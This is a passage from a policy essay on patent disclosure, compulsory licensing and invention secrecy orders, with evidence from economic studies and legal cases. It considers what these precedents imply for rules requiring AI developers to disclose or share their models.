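Neither number shows how the Act changed research spending in the whole economy. Valentine's 10% to 13% is a gap between two groups, and her comparison firms could read the newly published applications while giving up little secrecy themselves. If they did more research as a result, part of the gap is their gain. (Valentine does not make this point; it follows from the design.)

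The Act may also have done harm through the stock market. The business school IESE describes a study of 1,916 firms which found that the Act attracted short-term investors to the most innovative and complex companies. A predictable publication date gave these investors information to trade on, and they tend to be less patient with long research projects than other owners.

### Who reads a patent?

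Legal scholars have long doubted that patents teach people much, and *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure* (Chien, 2016) explains why. Lawyers write patents for other lawyers, in vague and abstract language. One patent describes a slice of bread as "a first bread layer having a first perimeter surface coplanar to a contact surface". Because applicants race to file first, they often describe inventions that are still at an early stage. Inventors may also leave out important details that they can keep secret.

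Some engineers also avoid reading patents. American courts can punish infringement more severely if it is wilful, so a company may prefer that its staff not know what its rivals have patented.

The survey evidence is more favourable. Ouellette surveyed researchers twice about their use of patents. Hegde and colleagues cite her work as showing that inventors regard patents as an important source of technical knowledge, and Baruffaldi and Simeth cite it as finding that late publication makes patents less useful. Chien reports that technical staff routinely rank patents below scientific publications and conversations with customers, suppliers and new colleagues. These findings are compatible, because a source can be worth reading and still rank well below others. Researchers who say that patents are useful also may not be typical of those who never read them.

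Better-written patents do appear to encourage follow-on innovation. Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation*, relied on the fact that some examiners enforce the disclosure rules less strictly than others and that applicants are assigned to examiners largely by chance. Patents from lenient examiners contained poorer descriptions and led to less follow-on innovation. Because the quality of the invention didn't determine who got a lenient examiner, this is some of the best evidence that the content of a patent matters. But the rules also have to work on applicants who would rather say little. Kim found that companies with a lot to lose responded to the Act by obscuring the commercially revealing parts of their patents.

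Chien accepts most of the sceptics' complaints but thinks reformers focus too much on the patent document. A reader also needs to know whether the patent is still in force, whether anyone sells a product that uses it and whether the owner grants licences. For a company building a music service, a patent that a competitor uses matters far more than a hundred similar ones that nobody uses. She thinks chemical and drug patents work relatively well partly because they come with this kind of context. Chemists can search for them in databases, and they describe products that later reach the market. Her remedies include earlier publication and an end to the legal penalty for reading patents.

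She also argues that a patent can spread knowledge without anyone reading it. An inventor who has filed can safely publish a scientific paper, as Google's researchers did with the transformer, or sell the technology together with the know-how that the patent omits. Earlier publication seems to have helped such sales. Hegde and Luo found that after the Act, patents were about 30 percentage points more likely to be licensed before grant. The 2022 working paper attributes this increase to lower search costs.

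### What a citation records

Nearly all the evidence for faster learning depends on citations, which serve a legal purpose. American applicants must report any relevant earlier patents they know of, and examiners use these to decide how much the new patent may cover. An inventor may therefore cite a patent that taught her nothing. Citation counts also miss people who learn a great deal from a patent but never file one, such as an engineer who reads an application and decides to abandon a project.

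Fadeev (2024), in *Creative Construction*, raises a more serious doubt. He found that about 76% of citations between listed American companies come from business partners such as suppliers and customers. One IBM patent received an exceptional 218 citations, 94% of them from a single supplier. Inventors who had cited a patent heavily cited it much less often after they changed employers. Fadeev concludes that citations largely reflect knowledge that companies deliberately share with chosen partners, and that a stranger reading the same patent may lack the secrets needed to use it.

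The Act might then have raised citations without spreading knowledge. A supplier that already knew about an invention through its customer could cite the application only after the patent office published it. One test in the working paper counts against this explanation. A company already knows about its own inventions, so if earlier publication only made known inventions easier to cite, companies should also have cited their own patents more often. Hegde and colleagues found no consistent increase in these self-citations, but they acknowledge that the test is imperfect because the Act may also have changed how much companies built on their own earlier work.

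The strongest evidence that people learn from published patents is therefore the evidence that doesn't depend on citation counts, such as that from blocked claims and patent libraries. I think earlier publication has a modest but real effect.

### Inventions that never reach the patent office

All these studies observe only inventors who applied for a patent, so they miss those who never applied. Someone who can keep an invention secret may not apply, and a publication rule would then not disclose the invention.

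Records of world's fairs let economic historians study unpatented inventions. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser, 2012) covers more than 8,000 British and American innovations exhibited at these fairs between 1851 and 1915. Of the British innovations exhibited in 1851, 89% had no patent. Differences between British and American patent law had little influence on whether inventors sought patents. Inventors mostly patented in industries where a competitor could take the product apart and copy it, and relied on secrecy elsewhere.

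Scientific advances such as the periodic table, which appeared in 1869, made it easier to work out what a rival's chemical product contained. Secrecy became less effective, and chemical inventors turned to patents in much larger numbers. Moser (2011), in *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?*, found that American chemical innovation then became less concentrated geographically. This finding, which does not depend on citations, suggests that patents spread knowledge to new places. However, the scientific advances might have spread chemical knowledge by themselves, and it is hard to separate their effect from that of patents.

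Patent law may also affect which inventions people pursue. An earlier study of the fairs, *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser, 2003), found no evidence that countries with patent laws produced more innovations. Inventors in countries without them concentrated on fields where secrecy worked well, such as food processing and scientific instruments. Exhibits are only a sample of inventions, and a manufacturer could display a product while hiding how he made it, so the fairs probably understate the amount of secrecy.

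The American Act of 1999 did not cause an obvious shift toward secrecy. Only 8.6% of successful applicants opted out of early publication, although the share reached 25% in some fields, including electric circuits. Patenting rose relative to Europe, by 6.2% according to the working paper's introduction and by 7.9% to 11.9% in its detailed results. But these totals can't show whether a few companies withheld their most valuable inventions.

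### Conditions for applying the results to models

None of these economists studied trained AI models, so applying their findings to such models is an inference. The closest match to what they studied would be a rule requiring developers to publish a technical description of each model some months after release. We could expect the same modest gains only if several conditions held.

Developers would need some protection once they had published. The inventors in these studies had chosen to apply for a patent, and could later claim royalties from anyone who used the published invention. A developer who keeps a model on its own servers is more like Moser's exhibitors who relied on secrecy. If disclosure were required only in exchange for an optional legal right, such a developer might decline the right. If disclosure were compulsory and developers got nothing in return, losing secrecy could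 discourage research more than it did in Valentine's study.

The descriptions would also have to be useful. Developers would have the same reasons as patent applicants to write vaguely, and a training recipe that omitted how the developer selected its data could look complete to an official but not help a competitor much. Dyer and colleagues' results suggest that strict examiners would help, but a government would need to find people who could judge the descriptions.

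Baruffaldi and Simeth found that the benefits of patent disclosure went largely to readers close to the field. Few organisations have enough chips to train a frontier model, so publishing a full training recipe would mostly help the developer's direct rivals. They might avoid repeating some expensive experiments, but most of the loss would fall on the developer. Disclosing safety tests and methods for preventing misuse is more promising, because other developers and outside researchers could learn from them without gaining much help in building a competing product.

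The timing of disclosure would be harder to settle for AI models than it was for patents. Eighteen months is a short delay for a drug, but a language model may have a successor well before then. The working paper found that the Act raised research spending most in industries where technology moved quickly, which favours a shorter delay, but a shorter delay would also take away more of the developer's lead.

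The patent studies are a poor guide to the compulsory release of weights because they concern the publication of text, not the handover of a working product. They also count all follow-on invention as a benefit, whatever its purpose. If early publication helped someone develop and patent a more dangerous weapon, the citation would count as a gain.

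## What happened when governments made owners license their inventions?

A compulsory licence lets rivals use an invention, whereas early publication only lets them read about it. Governments have forced the licensing of medicines, enemy-owned chemical patents and all of a telephone monopoly's patents. In the chemical and telephone cases, many similar patents were not subject to compulsory licensing, so economists could compare what inventors did next with and without the licences.

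### Legal grounds for a compulsory licence

Article 5A of the Paris Convention, an 1883 patent treaty since revised several times, lets countries grant compulsory licences to prevent abuses of a patent, such as leaving the invention unused. A firm that wants a licence because the owner isn't using the invention must wait until three years after grant or four years after filing, whichever is later. The owner can defeat the request by giving a legitimate reason for not using it.

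TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), adds conditions for compulsory licences but does not limit the grounds for granting them. The main provision, reproduced in IPPT's *Article 31*, requires officials to judge each case on its merits and the would-be user to have first tried to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms. Governments can waive the negotiation requirement in a national emergency or for public non-commercial use. The licence must be non-exclusive, no broader or longer than its purpose requires, and mainly for the domestic market. The owner is entitled to adequate payment and an independent review.

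Section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code gives the US government a more direct power to use any patented invention without the owner's permission. Contractors who act with the government's authorisation can do the same. The owner cannot stop them but can sue the government for reasonable compensation. Sometimes the threat of overriding a patent is enough to lower a price. In 2001, after someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, the health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and Bayer nearly halved the drug's price.

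American law also allows compulsory licensing of nuclear patents, and courts can order licensing to break up a monopoly. Many of these antitrust orders are consent decrees, settlements that a judge approves without a finding of guilt. The royalty can be low or zero because the aim is to restore competition. TRIPS lets governments waive prior negotiation and the domestic-market limit when correcting anti-competitive conduct.

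### German chemistry in American hands

Before the First World War, German firms dominated organic chemistry in the United States. They received 70% of the American patents granted on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In October 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American firms use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. A week before the armistice, Congress extended the Act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. Between 1919 and 1926, the Chemical Foundation licensed them non-exclusively to American firms at below-market rates.

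Cheap access to German inventions might have led American chemists to invent less, or it might have given them something to build on. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, tested which effect was stronger. They divided the field into 7,248 narrow patent subclasses, 336 of which contained at least one of 727 licensed patents. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how American inventors' patenting changed in the licensed subclasses and in the others.

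New tariffs and better scientific training helped American chemists in every subclass, so neither should distort the comparison between licensed and unlicensed subclasses. American inventors obtained 0.151 more patents a year per licensed subclass than would be expected from that comparison, an increase of about 24% over the average of 0.619. The paper's headline estimate is a more conservative 20%.

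American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena therefore repeated the analysis with every enemy-owned patent that firms could have licensed, whether or not anyone did, and the estimate fell only slightly. They also ran the test on French inventors, who could not get these licences, and found no effect. If demand for the products had caused the rise, French patents in those subclasses would probably have risen too.

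The increase was strongest for patents granted after 1931. Because patents took two or three years to grant, the largest increase in applications began around 1928, six to nine years after the Foundation issued most of the licences.

The patents left out too much, which was one reason for the delay. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make the gout drug cinchophen from a confiscated German patent and failed. The German company BASF had withheld critical information from its patent application for the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate the process.

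Firms seem to have acquired the missing know-how by making the chemicals themselves. In a separate analysis of Du Pont, Moser and Voena found that the company's own licences had roughly four times the effect of other firms' licences. Those other licences still had some effect, so part of the benefit reached the wider industry.

### Bell's patents and Bell's customers

The Bell System ran most of the American telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. In 1949 the US government sued, accusing Bell of shutting other manufacturers out of the equipment market. A 1956 consent decree made Bell license all its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, without royalties, but did not break up the company. Many of the patents had nothing to do with telephones, because Bell's research laboratories, which had invented the transistor, worked on a wide range of technologies.

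Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how often later patents cited Bell's patents and other companies' patents of the same age and technology, before and after the decree. Their 2017 working paper estimates that the decree raised follow-on innovation by 17%, mainly because young and small companies built on Bell's work. This fits the concern, described in their summary of the study, that dominant companies use patents to keep start-ups away from important technologies.

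The increase was lasting, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. Newcomers could now legally make Bell's telephone equipment, but the largest customer by far still bought from Western Electric. The working paper concludes that compulsory licensing could not open a market that Bell closed by other means. The licences helped least in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was meant to fix.

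The 17% figure is probably less reliable than the chemical result. It depends on citations, and a company with a free licence has little reason to avoid drawing attention to a Bell patent by citing it. The decree also kept Bell out of most other businesses, so a start-up that used a Bell patent in computing, for example, did not have to fear Bell as a competitor. This could account for some of the growth.

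### Did the owners cut their research?

Patent owners object that compulsory licences discourage future inventions. Moser and Voena recount that when Brazil issued a compulsory licence for Merck's HIV drug efavirenz in 2007, Merck called the decision an expropriation that would hurt patients who need new treatments.

In the 1970s, the economist F. M. Scherer tested whether compulsory licensing reduced research spending by comparing American companies under antitrust licensing decrees with others of similar size. The companies under decrees did not spend less on research, and if anything spent more. But antitrust authorities tend to pursue large, successful companies, which might have spent still more if they had not been sued. Scherer's earlier interviews, from the 1950s, suggested that some companies under decrees patented less and kept more secret. That response reduces what the public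 learns, but a comparison of research budgets would not detect it.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser studied the German companies that had lost their American patents. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, a research brief on their work, counts 4,706 confiscated German-owned patents, of which American firms licensed 1,246. German invention rose in the research fields where this licensing happened. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Innovation?* reports a 25% increase in patents that their owners later paid to renew, a sign that the inventions were valuable. The increase was 30% when the economists measured exposure to licensing by the patents Germans owned in the United States rather than the licences American firms chose to take.

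Companies whose patents the Americans had licensed began to patent more in the affected fields, and the number of firms doing research in those fields also grew. Baten and his co-authors think competition explains this, because a company that has lost its lead in one product has a reason to develop a better one.

This evidence is less reassuring about how owners behave when they expect a compulsory licence than about how they behave after one. A German chemist in 1910 could not have cut his research for fear of a law that the United States passed later, during the First World War. The decree against Bell likewise offered free licences only on existing patents. If a government routinely licensed every successful invention, investors would take that into account before investing, and neither episode shows how they would react.

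### Vaccines and the missing know-how

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend several kinds of intellectual property protection for COVID-19 products, including trade secret protection. The decision members reached on 17 June 2022 was much narrower. For five years, it let eligible developing countries authorise production of patented COVID-19 vaccines without the owner's consent. They did not have to negotiate with the owner first, and they could take the humanitarian purpose into account when setting the payment.

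TRIPS already allowed most of this in an emergency. The decision mainly added the freedom to export any share of the vaccines without following a cumbersome existing procedure. It did not cover treatments or tests, and it did not require any company to hand over know-how.

Know-how mattered a great deal for these vaccines. An mRNA vaccine consists of genetic instructions inside tiny particles of fat. To make it reliably, a manufacturer needs very pure ingredients, the right settings for mixing them, and tests that catch bad batches. Patents describe much of this only in general terms, and the details are in the original company's manuals and its staff's experience. Regulators also examine how a vaccine is made, so a new manufacturer without the original company's data has to produce a lot of its own evidence.

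In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, which provides a rough test of what patent permission achieves alone. The promise did not lead to widespread copying. Afrigen, a South African company in a programme backed by the World Health Organization, set out to reproduce the vaccine without Moderna's help and had made laboratory quantities by early 2022. A capable team could evidently work out a good deal from public information, but Afrigen was still far from approved mass production.

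AstraZeneca voluntarily licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute of India and shared the know-how to make it. The Institute made more than a billion doses, but the know-how was only one of its advantages. It was already one of the world's largest vaccine manufacturers, and the vaccine used a more familiar technology than mRNA.

The WTO decision was never fairly tested, because by June 2022 many countries had more vaccine than they could use, and a new manufacturer had little reason to start production.

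Even an ordinary drug can take time to copy. After Brazil issued a compulsory license for efavirenz in 2007, it imported generic versions from India, and its public laboratory took nearly two years to begin supplying the drug.

### Europe's crisis licence

The European Union wrote its own crisis rules after the pandemic and decided not to compel the transfer of know-how. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) lets the European Commission grant one compulsory licence valid across the Union. It came into force on 19 January 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU Regulation on Compulsory Licenses in Crisis or Emergency Situations*.

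The European Commission can grant a compulsory licence only after the Union has formally declared a crisis, and only if voluntary agreements or other measures could not secure the product in reasonable time. It must also let the owner comment. It bases the owner's payment on the economic value of the licensed activities and may consider public money that helped develop the invention. The licence ends automatically when the crisis ends.

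Article 2 states that the regulation imposes no duty to disclose trade secrets, and the preamble states the same for undisclosed know-how. Companies may still agree to share their know-how. Preiss (2025), in *Trade secret guardrails toughened in EU's agreement on crisis licensing bill*, described the exclusion as a win for drug companies such as Pfizer and Moderna.

ECTA (2025), an association of intellectual property practitioners, asked whether Article 13 might entitle a licensee to the know-how anyway. The article prohibits any act or omission by owners that could undermine the licensing process, and withholding know-how could make a licence useless. A court would probably reject that argument, because the rest of the text plainly excludes a duty to share know-how.

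The Commission must instead choose licensees that can already make the product quickly. This could work for a conventional drug that several firms know how to make, but the patent owner may be the only company that can quickly make a new kind of vaccine.

The regulation caps how much of the product licensees may make, requires them to label it and keep records, and bans them from exporting it. Customs officers can stop suspicious shipments. These controls suit boxes of medicine but would be far less effective for a digital file, which never passes through customs.

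### Google's search data

In a recent antitrust case, an American court ordered Google to share some of its secret data. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through agreements that made it the exclusive default search engine on browsers and phones. The agreements brought Google more users, whose searches gave it more data to improve its results, while rivals got too little data to catch up. Banning exclusive deals would have left Google with this advantage, so in a final judgment of 5 December 2025 the judge also ordered it to share data.

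The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) summarises the order. Google must give approved rivals a one-time snapshot of certain data from its index, the catalogue of web pages it draws results from, and share some of the data it collects from users' searches. For five years it must also supply them with search results and text advertisements to show in their own services. Rivals may use Google's results for at most 40% of their queries in the first year, and the limit then falls so that they have to develop their own search engines.

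The judge made the data-sharing order narrower than the government wanted, partly to preserve Google's and its rivals' incentives to innovate. Google keeps its algorithms, ranking signals and trained models, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's summary, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. Approved rivals pay only the marginal cost of the snapshot, according to press coverage collected in Tsai's *Google Search Remedies*.

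The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) also limits the data to "Qualified Competitors". They must meet data security standards, accept regular security and privacy audits, pose no risk to American national security and show that they plan to invest and compete. AI companies can qualify if they plan to compete with search engines. The judge expected OpenAI to have no trouble renewing its approval.

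Google wanted every recipient to prove each year that it still met these conditions. Otherwise, it argued, a company could get the data and then abandon its plans to compete or become a security risk. The government called yearly checks red tape and preferred to audit companies that seemed suspicious. Judge Mehta sided with Google because the harm would probably have happened by the time anyone had a reason to start an audit.

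Nobody yet knows whether the order will help competition. In May 2026 the judge refused to suspend the data sharing during Google's appeal because the sharing was still months away (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google may ask again once a competitor is ready to receive the data (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026).

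The government has appealed too. It wants to ban all Google payments for default placement, but no longer asks the courts to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing about what the order requires, and Google says the enforcers' latest demands go beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

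### When forced licensing led to more invention

In both cases, licensees were able to use the patents. American chemical companies could build factories and hire chemists, and they had years to work out what the German patents omitted. The small companies that used Bell's patents outside telecommunications could find customers, but in telephone equipment they had almost nobody to sell to, despite having the same legal rights.

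Any number of firms could also take a licence, and they paid little or nothing for it. The owners had already made the inventions, so the orders could not reduce the work that had gone into them. A compulsory licence with a high royalty, or one that investors expected years in advance, might have quite different results.

Applying these results to AI models is again an inference. A compulsory licence on the transformer patent would change little, because developers worldwide already build on that design. The weights of the leading closed models are much more valuable, but they are secret, and permission to use them is useless to a rival that has no copy. A government would have to make the developer either give its rivals the files or run the model for them on its own computers.

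A company that receives a model's weights gets a finished product, so it would avoid much of the difficulty that vaccine makers faced. But sharing weights might lead to less later invention than licensing the German patents did, because American chemists learned by working out how to make the products, and a company with the weights can skip that work.

The order against Google is the closest precedent for such a handover. It requires Google to share data with a few vetted companies but lets Google keep its trained models.

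## How do governments keep dangerous inventions out of published patents?

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, American officials can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention, even if the inventor developed it privately without government money. Congress passed the first such law during the First World War, revived it in 1940, and made the power permanent in the 1951 Act.

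### From application to secrecy order

Patent office staff screen every new application, including provisional ones, for subjects such as weapons, encryption, aerospace and nuclear technology. They use a list of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply. Inventors cannot check the list before they file. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that tracks government secrecy, has a 1971 edition and a redacted 2009 edition, but FAS (2010) reported that the government had refused to release the current version.

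If an application looks sensitive, the patent office sends it to a defence agency that knows the technology, and everyone who reads it there must sign a dated acknowledgment. If the head of the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. Sierra IP Law's guide *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains that the invention's commercial value plays no part in the agency head's decision.

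USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest lets the applicant use and share the information fairly freely, and apply for patents in certain countries, as long as none of this is an unlawful export. The second covers classified information, which the applicant must handle like any other classified material. The third, a general order, covers everything else, including requests from agencies outside the Department of Defense. It typically forbids the inventor from telling anyone who did not already know about the invention.

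The examiner keeps working on an application under a secrecy order until it is ready for approval, and then the process stops until the order ends. The patent office keeps the papers in a locked vault and does not let applicants file them electronically.

A secrecy order lasts one year, but the patent office must renew it whenever the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy, and there is no limit on renewals. In wartime an order continues until a year after hostilities end, and in a national emergency until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950, during the Korean War, kept orders in force without annual renewal until 1979.

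Inventors cannot avoid the screening by applying abroad first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to file in another country, unless six months have passed since the American filing and no secrecy order is in force. The American application counts as a request for this licence. Inventors can also ask for one sooner, and the patent office expects about 7,000 such requests a year.

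### Penalties and compensation

An inventor who knowingly discloses a secret invention can go to prison for up to two years, pay a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The Commissioner may also treat the invention as abandoned, and the inventor then loses any claim to compensation.

Inventors can ask the USPTO to lift an order or relax its terms, but it passes the request to the defence agency for a decision. Inventors can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order, which is fewer than one for every thousand orders in force. Many inventors may not object to secrecy, since they work on government contracts, while others may think a petition is hopeless.

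Section 183 of the patent statute entitles inventors to compensation for losses caused by secrecy and for the government's own use of the invention. An inventor first applies to the agency that asked for the secrecy order. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The 75% limit applies only to what the agency can pay before a lawsuit, although critics sometimes describe it as a limit on total compensation.

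The inventor's main difficulty is proving the loss, because the order forbids approaching the customers and investors who could show what the invention was worth. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), a court accepted that lost financing and lost licensing deals could in principle justify compensation, but after a trial the inventor got nothing because his evidence of damage was speculative. Another court held in *Hornback v. United States* (1994) that inventors cannot instead sue under the constitutional ban on taking private property without compensation. Some inventors do get paid. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000, according to *Invention Secrecy*, FAS's index of documents on the subject.

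A secrecy order on a private inventor also restricts speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. *Invention Secrecy Hits Recent High* (Aftergood, 2018) calls such orders constitutionally suspect. But in 2013 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found no sign that anyone had challenged one in court on free speech grounds.

### Orders in force

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the patent office's figures for recent fiscal years, including "John Doe" orders, which cover private inventions that the government did not support and has no stake in.

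| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Lifted | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

Over these five years the government imposed 674 orders and lifted 81. New orders nearly tripled in 2024, when the Navy asked for 168 and the Air Force for 113. Orders on classified information rose from 8 to 94. Outsiders can't tell from these totals whether inventors filed more sensitive applications or officials became stricter.

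Secrecy orders are still very rare. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts them at about 50 a year among 600,000 applications, or one in 12,000. That is close to the 2020 figure but much too low for 2024, when officials imposed roughly one for every 1,700 applications. Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, says he has not encountered one in more than 25 years as a patent attorney.

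Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped develop (FAS, 2016), so the people affected often already had a government customer. The private share varies widely. John Doe orders, which cover privately developed inventions, made up 43 of the 85 new orders in 2018 and none in 2024.

An inventor may gain little when the government lifts a secrecy order. It lifted 77 in 2018, and when Aftergood asked whether any of those inventions had since been patented, the patent office had no record of one.

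### Eleven thousand wartime orders

Economists can hardly study inventions that are still secret, but many inventions kept secret during the Second World War later became public. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes a system in which four government agencies reviewed sensitive patent applications. Any one of them could obtain a secrecy order, but all four had to agree before the patent office would lift it. By mid-June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, on roughly one application in 25. In the peak years, it issued them on more than half of all applications in cryptography and radar.

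The government then lifted nearly all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear inventions.

The mass release made the study possible. It turned thousands of secret applications into ordinary public patents, which Gross could identify from lists in the wartime agencies' archives. It also ended nearly all the orders on the same date, so how long an invention stayed secret depended mainly on when its inventor had applied. An application from 1940 could be secret for five years, and one from early 1945 for only a few months. If officials had reviewed the orders one by one, they would presumably have released the least important inventions first, and nobody could have separated the effect of secrecy from the effect of importance.

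That separation matters because officials had chosen unusually important inventions. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same age and technology, so a simple comparison would make secrecy appear to help an invention. Gross instead compared secret patents with non-secret ones filed in the same year and tracked how the gap changed from 1940 to 1945. He also followed about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not order kept secret.

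Firms moved away from fields in which they had received many secrecy orders. The estimates imply that a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with hardly any secret applications. The gap lasted until at least 1960. It was 67 points for firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, and small and statistically uncertain for firms with government research contracts.

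Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks many did change their research, because small firms reacted most, and it is usually large firms that switch between patents and trade secrets.

Secrecy also held back later inventions. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive any citation than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer, after allowing for the change in non-secret patents. Government contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with trusted suppliers, showed no such pattern. Patents kept secret for longer received fewer citations from inventions filed three or four years later, but the gap then mostly faded.

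These citations differ from the modern ones that economists use to study patent publication. Patent examiners added most of them, so they show that a closely related invention followed, but not that its inventor had read the earlier patent. The records also begin only in 1947. Gross therefore checked the result by tracking new technical words from patent titles and found a similar pattern.

The evidence on sales comes from the product catalogues of Du Pont, the chemical company that received the most secrecy orders. About 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. The catalogues cover only one company, and customers may have been able to buy substitutes elsewhere.

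The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, which according to Gross include "radar", "fission" and "penicillin", were no more common before 1945 than new words from other patents. In 1945 their use jumped in other patents and in the millions of books Google has scanned. Words from applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret showed no such jump.

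This is good evidence of public silence, but it cannot show how much of the silence the orders caused, because the government was also classifying its own research and newspapers were following wartime censorship rules. Public silence also does not rule out spying. Soviet agents obtained detailed information about the atomic bomb while the word "fission" was scarce in print.

Gross could not establish how the secrecy orders affected American invention as a whole. The fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so any overall damage may have been limited.

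### Nuclear inventions

Congress wrote stricter rules for nuclear technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954, nobody can patent an invention that is useful only in an atomic weapon. The Act also revoked existing patents on such inventions and entitled their owners to compensation. An invention with other uses can still get a patent, but the owner has no rights over its use in atomic weapons.

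The inventor of something useful only in a weapon can apply for an award instead, though the government does not have to grant one. Inventors can also claim compensation when the government uses their nuclear patents. In 1953 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues received $300,000 for a method of slowing neutrons, which they had patented in 1940.

The 1954 Act added a form of compulsory licensing for civilian technology. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, could declare that a patent affected the public interest if the invention was of primary importance to nuclear energy. Other firms could then apply for a licence and pay the owner a reasonable royalty. This power covered only patents applied for before September 1979, so it now has no practical effect.

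The Act's strictest feature is that it applies even before anyone files a patent application. Inventors must report certain nuclear inventions to the government within 180 days unless they file an application that describes them. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is also what lawyers call "born secret", which means it is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

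### Two encryption orders in 1978

Secrecy orders met public resistance when university researchers and private inventors began working on encryption, which had largely been a government field. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order in April 1978. The university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

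Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle received a secrecy order the same month for the Phasorphone, an inexpensive voice scrambler for telephones and radios that they had invented and hoped to sell to the public. They went to the newspapers, and the government withdrew the order in October. Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, later described the order as an attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed.

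Both inventors got their secrecy orders withdrawn through publicity, not by winning in court. Outside researchers were already publishing work on encryption, which helped because the government had less to lose by giving way. An engineer with an obscure sensor and without a university's support would have found it harder to interest a newspaper, especially if the order barred him from describing what the sensor did.

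### Japan's published list

Japan had no comparable peacetime system for decades until May 2024, when it introduced one under an economic security law passed in 2022. The patent office screens applications and the Cabinet Office examines the sensitive ones, a two-step process like that of the United States. Secrecy lasts for up to a year and can be renewed, and the state must compensate the inventor for losses that secrecy would ordinarily cause.

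Unlike the American government, Japan publishes its list of sensitive technologies, which covers 25 fields. For ten of these, where civilian uses are common, the patent office refers an invention only if it meets a further condition, such as a military purpose or government funding. An inventor can therefore judge the risk before applying. But foreign governments can also see which technologies Japan considers sensitive, although they probably learn little from a list of broad fields.

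Japanese applicants also get a warning before the government imposes secrecy, and they can then withdraw the application. If they do, the patent law's ban on disclosure no longer applies to them, though export controls and other laws may. This is fairer to inventors, but someone determined to publish a dangerous invention can give up the patent and do so.

### Inventions that secrecy orders miss

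American law has a similar gap at an earlier stage, because the 1951 Act covers inventions mainly through patent applications. A company that relies on trade secrecy may never send the patent office anything to screen, and a researcher can publish before applying. In 1977 three MIT researchers circulated RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of the internet's traffic, months before they filed for an American patent. Disclosing it early lost them the chance to patent it in most other countries, and by the time they filed, a secrecy order could not have hidden the method.

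Heavier use of secrecy orders could widen this gap. In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on extending them to inventions that mattered to the economy rather than to defence. According to Gross, companies and lawyers' groups warned that this would drive research away from the American patent system. The government would then screen fewer of the inventions it was worried about, and the public would learn less about harmless ones. Better compensation would reduce the risk, since inventors would have less reason to avoid applying.

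A secrecy order also cannot make public information secret again. Wartime officials accepted this and could lift an order once they found that the enemy had similar technology. The same limit applied even to the born-secret rule. In 1979, the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information.

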